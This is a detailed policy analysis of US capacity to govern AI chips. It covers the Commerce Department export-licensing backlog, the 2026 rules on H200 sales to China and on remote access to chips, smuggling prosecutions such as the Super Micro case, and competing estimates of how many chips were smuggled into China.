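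Informal influence is a poor substitute for a clear legal power. Under the AI Act, companies know in advance what officials may ask for and what penalties they could face for refusing. An American developer that gets a private request from the White House has to guess at both. Congress could copy the European power to demand information and access without copying the rest of the Act, and American officials could enforce it against American companies more easily than European officials can.

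The comparison of budgets also leaves out America's security agencies. The NSA has technical staff, so the US institute's $10 million is only part of what the government can draw on. Britain can similarly draw on GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, whose former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, was UK AISI's interim director earlier in 2026. Including the security agencies on both sides would probably narrow or reverse the British lead.

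Secret expertise cannot fully replace a public institute. The NSA can tell the president that a model threatens military networks, but hospitals and small businesses need advice they can read. UK AISI's published results give British companies some of that advice, because the government paid for testers who could work publicly. The United States could do the same fairly easily, since it can already get access to the models and has an institute that has published this kind of work before.

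## Licensing AI chip exports: the backlog and the November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security has binding power over chips, much as the EU's AI Office has over models. But by spring 2026 the bureau had 19% fewer staff than in 2024, and the administration kept giving it harder work. In January it had to start judging which Chinese buyers could have Nvidia's H200 chips. Since November it has also had to find out which Chinese companies rent chips in other companies' data centres.

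### From application to decision

The company that ships the chips normally applies for the license through the bureau's online system. This company may be the chip designer, a server maker, a distributor, or a foreign firm that wants to send the chips on to another country. The application describes the chips and their intended use, and names the buyer, any middlemen and the end user.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the bureau has nine days to decide a license application itself, return it or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy can review applications and have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce official, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. The process should take at most 90 days, not counting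 time officials spend checking on a buyer abroad or seeking assurances from its government.

Reviewers need to know who owns the buyer and whether it could use the chips it has ordered. In 2025 the bureau published a list of warning signs, including a data centre without enough power, cooling or floor space for the chips it claims to need (Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*). Officials can detect this without a site visit if someone asks for the electricity contract. Finding out who will log in to the chips a year later is much harder, so the bureau attaches conditions to the licence and relies on the buyer to keep them.

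An applicant who is refused a license can appeal to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau. The regulations give him no other defined role in individual cases.

### Fewer licences and longer waits

In a Bloomberg investigation dated 10 April 2026, more than 20 people, all speaking anonymously, described turnover of nearly 20% among the bureau staff who write rules and handle licences (Bloomberg Law, *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck*, 2026; full text in TTNews, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*).

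Two counts support that figure. The reporters used LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews to trace the 218 employees of the Export Administration, the unit that handles applications, and found that nearly a fifth had left. The whole bureau shrank by 101 people, or 19%, after 2024, according to government personnel data. Only the personnel data account for replacements, and the two declines are similar, so the bureau does not seem to have refilled most of the jobs.

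The losses were heaviest among senior staff. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025, and nine of the officials who left had worked at the bureau for a decade or more. Those who left included the director in charge of chip licensing and at least 15 licensing officers. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of them were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. Even if that is true, their successors will need time to learn how to read a chip's specifications or trace a buyer's ownership.

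Bloomberg also reported that the bureau processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024. The same insider blamed a 15% fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Together these could account for the whole fall, since 43 days is about 12% of the year and 0.85 × 0.88 is about 0.75. But this assumes that licensing stopped completely during the shutdown and that the bureau never caught up. Some exporters may also have stopped applying because they expected a long wait.

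Licences were already delayed before the shutdown began in October. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip makers' lobby, found that its members' licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. A better explanation than the shutdown is an order to licensing officers, soon after the administration took office, to suspend all processing. Bloomberg's reporters examined photographs of an officer's written procedures, which showed the pause still in effect in March 2025.

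Bloomberg compares the 76 days with the bureau's average of 38 days in fiscal 2023, when it processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them. Waits may not have doubled, though, because the bureau's average includes every kind of export. According to the insider, a chip bound for an allied country needs a licence only if it could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, so the SIA's members were reporting on unusually difficult cases. Waits almost certainly grew, but nobody outside the government can say by how much. When Bloomberg's story appeared, the bureau had not published its annual reports for 2024 or 2025.

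### Closer control and less advice

Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and now has a computer system for doing so. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly often demands the final word, though the insider denied this and said tighter control had not caused a backlog. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the bureau's "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" such decisions were over.

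This defence has some merit. A mistaken approval is hard to undo once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, and an 85% approval rate is little evidence of how carefully officials reviewed the applications. A political appointee should probably see a sale of thousands of advanced chips. But 38,000 applications a year is about 150 every working day, and spending three minutes on each would take Kessler's whole day. The veto need not slow other applications if Kessler blocks only a few, but staff may delay routine approvals while they wait to see whether a senior official objects. The veto also weakens the appeal process, because a company might have to appeal to the official who had already blocked its licence.

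When companies complain of delays, Kessler reportedly tells them to call him. A company like Nvidia can do that easily, but a small maker of laboratory equipment may not know about the offer.

Exporters also need general advice, such as how the bureau classifies a product or how thoroughly they should check a customer. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the Commerce Department now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. The bureau still issues some guidance, such as the 2025 list of warning signs. But without someone to ask, a cautious exporter may apply for licences it doesn't need, which lengthens the queue, and a careless one may ship without checking whether it needs a licence. Foreign officials also had fewer people to ask, because the bureau's International Policy Office,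 which worked with allied governments on export controls, had no staff by April 2026.

Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement, not for the unit that decides on licences.

### Selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy some American AI chips. The rule that put this into effect in January 2026 covers chips that are already on sale in the United States and fall below two limits. One limit is on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read and write data. The other is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.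 The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications for qualifying chips case by case only if the exporter certifies a long list of facts. The table groups the main ones from the bureau's rule and adds an assessment of how officials could check them.

| Condition | Evidence the exporter provides | How officials could check it |
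|---|---|---|
| The chips are no more powerful than stated | Tests by an independent US laboratory on samples from each shipment | Before export, fairly easily |
| China and Macau receive at most half the computing power that US customers have received from the same chip | Shipment figures | From company records |
| Sales do not delay US orders or use factory capacity needed for US customers | Supporting data on supply | With difficulty, because it depends on what factories would otherwise have made |
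| No military or blacklisted user gets access, in person or remotely | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of expected remote users from China and seven other places | Only by continued checks after installation |
| The buyer does not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | The exporter's assurance, obtained through the buyer if necessary | Hardly at all, because copying a file leaves no customs record |

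Officials can most easily check the licence conditions that apply before the chips leave, but the conditions that matter most for security apply afterwards, inside a Chinese company's data centre. The bureau only has to watch for smuggling when it refuses a licence, whereas after it grants one, somebody should monitor compliance with the conditions for as long as the chips are useful. Morrison Foerster also says that more licensed trade will take more resources to monitor.

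The bureau expected the policy to add only 100 applications a year to the existing 38,000. It estimated that applicants would spend 28.3 more hours on paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but not to do the work behind the certifications, and the estimate leaves out officials' time. A single application could also cover a very large number of chips.

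The day after the bureau issued the rule, Trump put a 25% tariff on the same chips when they enter the United States, with exemptions for imports that support American industry. Case-by-case review is available only for chips tested in the United States and exported from there, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States on its way to China. The Treasury therefore earns money when the bureau approves a sale. This gives the administration a financial interest in approving sales, though nobody has shown that it has led officials to approve a weak application.

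The January rule was also oddly inconsistent about location. A Chinese company could seek case-by-case review for H200s in its own data centre in China, but it faced a presumption of denial for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, where American officials might find it easier to inspect them. It could still rent H200s in Malaysia from somebody else without anyone needing a licence for the service.

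### How renting a chip became a matter for the bureau

The bureau had left remote access outside its rules, concluding in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position made sense when the usual concern was the transfer of a machine or a design, but less so once a company in Beijing could remotely train a model on thousands of chips it was not allowed to buy.

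The new rule, in force since 19 November, restricts shipments and transfers of chips when the parties know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. It does not treat renting out a chip as an export. Because it applies to movements of chips abroad, it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give the bureau explicit power over remote access itself.

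"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a total of about 32 million TPP, so the threshold would cover a training run of that size. It still allows a good deal of smaller work, including running finished models for customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites whose networks let them share work as one system. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. Each operator would see an amount below the threshold and have no reason to report it. Splitting a large training run that way would be slow and awkward, but the arrangement would work well enough for running models.

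### What a supplier has to find out

A company selling chips to a data centre must now learn who will rent them, where each tenant's ultimate parent is based and how much computing power the tenants will use in total. Under the bureau's regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

The data centre's operator has to do much the same, even if it took no part in the original sale, and repeat this as it takes on new customers. Tenants can change owners or rent out their share to others. An operator can check company registers and billing records, but a tenant using a front company will have made both look legitimate.

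The bureau learns all this mainly from applicants, which are the companies that believe they need a licence and are willing to apply for one. To find the others, it would have to compare chip sales with data centre ownership and cloud contracts around the world, most of which are private. It can demand records from an American chip maker, but it has less power over an operator in Indonesia, where its main leverage is the threat of cutting off future supplies.

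This is harder because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping and social media sites. The bureau says it exempted them because they do not pose the same threat as advanced AI models. That is reasonable, but the same chips can do either job, and an outsider can't tell which from looking at the building. Somebody would have to inspect the operator's logs, and the tenant's programs may be encrypted.

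### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already selling significant computing power to these companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027.

Operators must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it. If the bureau took 76 days, as it did for the SIA's members in early 2025, an operator would have had to apply by 3 December. The bureau may move faster on these applications, but they look harder than most because officials must examine every large Chinese tenant and decide case by case. If many operators apply in the same few weeks, the bureau will have to rush approvals, let good applicants miss the deadline or delay enforcing it.

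The legal position of past business is unclear too. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about the status of earlier data centre deals with Chinese remote users as "contestable". If operators who relied on the bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions fear that applying for a licence could draw attention to past deals the bureau now regards as offences, some will not apply, and the bureau will lose the information it most needs.

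### Licences for five countries

The bureau is concerned that advanced AI chips could be diverted from Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so exporters now need a licence to send them to any of the five, even if no Chinese company will use them. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

For each application, officials have to judge whether the stated buyer is real and will keep the chips. A licence requirement lets them learn about a sale before it happens instead of afterwards from a court case. They would still need someone to visit later, because even genuine documents cannot show that the chips stayed where they were delivered.

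The exemption for American-owned companies depends on reports about the shipments, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption saves the bureau a lot of work, because American cloud companies are large buyers in the region and easier to hold to account. They are still subject to the separate control on serving Chinese customers. An American company's data centre in Malaysia can get chips without the country licence, but its suppliers still need permission if it will rent out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms.

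The bureau has to confirm that each company claiming the exemption really is American, and smugglers have allegedly used front companies in the United States before. It also needs people to read the monthly reports. If nobody compares them with shipping records or visits a sample of sites, the reports will mostly be useful after something has gone wrong.

The rule also covers factories that make and package chips for other companies. When they handle an advanced chip, the bureau presumes it is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. The aim is to stop a company in such a country from designing its own AI chip and having it made in a third country. For this, the bureau relies on factory staff to know who is behind a design and what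 it is for.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed most of it. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days to control where advanced AI chips went worldwide. The rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, combined licence requirements with exceptions for lower-risk destinations and planned limits on how much computing power many countries could import.

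Chip makers disliked the rule from the start. SIA (2025) called the approach "poorly calibrated" and complained that the government had prepared it without formally consulting industry. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but later withdrew its most recent attempt at a replacement. For 18 months, exporters faced a rule that was still on the books but that the bureau had said it would not enforce. Parts of the rule had repeated older guidance, so lawyers could not be sure which obligations still applied.

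Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, praised Kessler for replacing national limits with confidential case-by-case terms, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Such terms can suit the risk better than a single number for a whole country, but officials have to negotiate each set, keep track of what each buyer promised and check that the buyer complies. That work depends more on experts, and the bureau has lost a fifth of its staff. National limits would have been cruder, but a small office could have run them largely by counting.

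### The bureau's reasons and the objections

The bureau calls the remote-access control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. It argues that a company barred from buying a chip should not be able to rent the same computing power, because models trained either way could help with weapons, spying or cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule on similar grounds in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The argument is sound, but it would be more persuasive if the same administration were not also offering to sell H200s to China, although these are older chips and the sales come with conditions.

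Politics probably affected the timing. The administration released the rule on 16 November, as Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over an affair with a former executive of a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China.

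According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau may have lacked the staff to write it, or the White House may not have trusted the Commerce Department to be strict enough. Either way, the bureau has to answer exporters' questions about a rule it did not write.

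Singapore responded cautiously. Two ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore has reason to be careful, because Commerce plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Local data centre companies in all five countries also have reason to complain, since an American competitor nearby can get the same chips without waiting for a licence.

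Cloud companies object to losing business. Even before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told data centre customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. One provider said this would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That test would not satisfy the bureau, because a large operator could earn only a tenth of its revenue from China and still far exceed 12 million TPP. Nvidia has since warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales (2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

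SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure covers less than three weeks and includes delays as well as cancellations, so much of the business could return once operators have licences. Alibaba, which sells cloud services and trains its own models, warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). For the bureau, the warning is a sign that the rule may work. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them in foreign data centres, which would reduce the rule's effect on companies with enough chips in China.

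Exporters and operators also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve "interim final" rules for emergencies. The procedure is less unusual for the bureau, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the normal requirement to consult, and it also issued the January rule on H200s without consultation. Speed had a practical justification, since advance notice would have let Chinese companies rush to sign contracts. But the SIA had complained about the same lack of consultation in 2025, and operators know more than the Treasury does about details such as this rule's threshold and its definition of linked data centres. Exporters and operators have until 19 January 2027 to send comments, which leaves the bureau 29 days to fix any mistakes before existing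 services need their licences.

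## Chip smuggling prosecutions and estimates of how many chips get through

Smugglers don't apply for export licenses, so most of what the public knows about them comes from criminal cases and journalists. Since the start of 2025, the Justice Department has announced at least six cases over AI chips bound for China, the largest involving $2.5 billion of servers. Far more chips probably reached China than these cases account for, but nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught, so every estimate of the total has a very wide range.

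### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds data-centre servers containing Nvidia's AI chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which says it is cooperating.

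The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, then on to the buyer. The buyer allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

The buyer spent the $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, but what reached China may have been worth less. The firmest figure for diversion is at least $510 million, over a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, in a passage quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI's study of total smuggling.

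Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025. To pass the audit, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Sun helped stage replicas again that December and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

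Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so the charges against them are still unproven. The FBI and the Bureau of Industry and Security investigated the case with the Justice Department's national security lawyers.

An updated indictment that prosecutors unsealed on 8 December adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company allegedly affiliated with the Chinese military. It also alleges that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Shao is believed to be in China. Megaspeed has called its business lawful and says it is investigating internally.

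Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025. A month later, prosecutors say, Liaw texted Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for servers with Nvidia chips and urged him to order 256 quickly. If that is true, Nvidia's refusal did not end the trade, because the smugglers could still try to buy from a company further down the supply chain. Liaw also allegedly pressed Super Micro's compliance staff to hurry when they questioned suspicious orders.

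### The Texas and Florida cases

In February 2026, David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of the bureau's enforcement, cited two other cases to Congress as evidence that the unit "punches well above its weight" (Peters (2026)). Both are much smaller, but officials stopped some of the chips in each.

In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They allegedly falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and more than $50 million came from China to fund the scheme. Authorities seized more than $50 million of chips in the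 wider investigation. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due in February 2026.

The same announcement covers two men who had been charged but not convicted. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly obtained chips through intermediaries and had workers in American warehouses relabel them with a fake brand before export. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips. He also allegedly helped invent a story to persuade federal authorities to release a shipment they had detained. The bureau's Dallas office, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI worked on the case.

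In the Florida case, agents arrested four people in November 2025. The case also involves a front company, Janford Realtor, that never handled any property. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) dates the alleged conspiracy from September 2023 and traces the goods through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments took 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the next two, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s. Homeland Security Investigations, the bureau and the Pentagon's criminal investigators handled the case. The announcement describes only charges, and prosecutors want to keep the 50 H200s.

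### The October 2026 arrest

On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles called EarthMade. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money, over more than $300 million of servers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes officials from the FBI, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Pentagon's investigative service. The FBI official went further than the charges and said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

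*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the indictment alleges EarthMade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, named permissible buyers in false documents, and sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, which is a lot for a small company to order without being asked who the end users were.

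### How long the shipments ran, and how investigators found them

| Case | Alleged start | First charges or guilty plea | Time between | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, two defendants not in custody |
| Texas | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months | At least $160 million shipped or attempted | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan charged |
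| Florida | September 2023 | November 2025 | 26 months | 400 chips allegedly shipped, two more shipments stopped | Four people charged |
| Lui | 2023 | September 2026 | 33 to 44 months | More than $300 million | Lui charged |

In a similar case, the Department of Justice charged three people in spring 2026 over a plan to send servers to China through Thailand. The plan allegedly began in May 2023, nearly three years before the charges.

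Officials knew something earlier than these gaps suggest. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, according to AP, and the bureau had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before anyone was charged, according to Epoch AI. Investigators may also wait to identify more of a network. But a chip is most valuable in its first few years, so a prosecution that begins two years into that period can punish the smuggler without depriving the Chinese buyer of much.

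The announcements don't include what first alerted investigators, so it is impossible to count how many cases began with a tip. The evidence they describe includes payments in the Texas, Florida and Lui cases, and bank records can survive long after the goods have left. The bureau has agents with experience in financial investigations. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, Fox describes investigating drug and money-laundering cases for four years before joining the bureau in 2024.

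Company records matter most in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors can compare purchase orders with what was in the warehouse. The company's August audit doesn't seem to have exposed the scheme, since the defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas from it in the government's inspection. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. In the Lui case, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China, so foreign authorities may have supplied crucial evidence.

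Customs declarations are less reliable by themselves because smugglers lie on them. Gong's associates allegedly declared their chips as generic computer parts. Declarations are more useful when officials compare them with data the smuggler does not control, such as a chip maker's sales records or another country's import figures.

### Building an estimate from known cases and from the black market

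The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It multiplied the estimated number of sellers trading banned chips in China by the number of chips a typical seller moved in a year. Both numbers came from a small body of journalism. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers. Some handled a few dozen chips a month, while others described deals for thousands.

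Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers 2024 and 2025 and measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The 400 A100s in the Florida case equal 126 H100-equivalents, while one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as more than two.

One half of the estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say somebody diverted, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody detected. In simplified form:

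total smuggled = (alleged amount × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's median estimate is that officials and reporters detect 25% of chip smuggling, with a range of roughly 10% to 80%. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It assumes a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

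The other half updates the CNAS method for Chinese sellers and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first half. Averaging the two gives a combined median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, has published a third estimate that extends the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these central estimates, with 90% ranges for the number of chips:

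| Estimate | Years | Chips | Range | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's range is also probably too narrow. It comes from averaging two estimates, which cancels out their errors only if the errors are unrelated, and some of the same chips and news stories may appear in both.

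In the first half of the calculation, Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly 90% of the total. The other cases are much smaller. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes one in Los Angeles over "tens of millions of dollars' worth" of chips. In April Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, partly because Megaspeed seemed to buy from other suppliers. The December indictment connects them, which makes the allegation against Megaspeed more credible but also means that the total may count some of the same servers twice.

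### A check from trade records

Trade records provide newer evidence of smuggling that does not depend on arrests. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have good reason to hide shipments leaving Malaysia but less reason to hide them on arrival in China, because China does not ban the sale of these chips.

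If every missing server had cost what Lui allegedly paid and contained eight chips, a common design, the gap would amount to about 90,000 chips. That is roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all routes, a plausible share for one country. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port or two customs services valuing them differently, and not every server contains a controlled chip. The mismatch is good evidence that a large amount of trade went unrecorded, but weaker evidence of how many AI chips it included.

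### How smuggling compares with China's legal supply

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 at roughly one million. The CNAS median estimate is equivalent to about one smuggled chip for every seven legal ones. But Nvidia had made most of the legal chips weaker to stay under the export limits, so counting chips understates the importance of the smuggled ones. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, with a median of 10%. The median for running finished models was 6%.

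By the end of 2025 the share was probably much higher. The 282,000 H100-equivalents in known allegations equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legitimate supply of roughly 1.2 million. If Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips are added to that supply, smuggled chips would make up about 19% of China's total AI computing power at the low end, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end. The low estimate would mean that export controls mostly worked and smuggling was a useful supplement, while the high estimate would mean that China got more AI computing power from smugglers than from all legitimate sources combined.

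None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the bureau left largely unrestricted until its November 2026 rule.

### Nvidia's position and the replies

Nvidia long disputed that chip smuggling was a serious problem. Jensen Huang had maintained that there was no evidence of diversion into China from nearby markets, but he reversed that position in December 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). He did so during a day of questioning in the House that lasted at least 11 hours. AFP's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) reports a senior Democrat's account that Huang had acknowledged some diversion. A Republican chairman said Huang had "recanted" and accused the company of "willful blindness" (Curi (2026), in *Willful blindness*).

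Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know. He also told lawmakers that the company had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, though he promised to "get to the bottom" of it. That is hard to accept without more explanation. According to the press reports behind Epoch AI's figures, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have been in storage or in transit, and Nvidia should be able to tell which from its records.

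A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government told Nvidia, and so part of what the company knew, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. If the department warned Nvidia about Megaspeed when it opened its inquiry in 2024, the company's defence looks weak, but if it said nothing for a year, much of the blame belongs with the department. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said there is no evidence that Huang broke the law.

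After the Thailand charges, Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That may well be true, and it is evidence that checking buyers can work, but it concerns only Nvidia's direct sales. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly obtained Nvidia's chips inside another company's servers, which careful screening of Nvidia's own customers would not have caught.

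At a Senate Banking Committee hearing two days after the House questioning, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why "our government let him do that" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission does little to settle the argument over how many chips get through, because "some chips" could mean 10,000 or a million.

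### Why more prosecutions do not reveal which way smuggling is going

The number of prosecutions alone can't show whether smuggling has increased, because it depends on both how many shipments smugglers send and what share officials catch. If smugglers send 100 shipments a year and officials catch 10% of them, there are 10 cases. A rise to 20 cases the next year could come from twice as many shipments, a catch rate twice as high, or smaller increases in both. The number of cases is an even less reliable measure of volume when one case involves hundreds of times more money than another.

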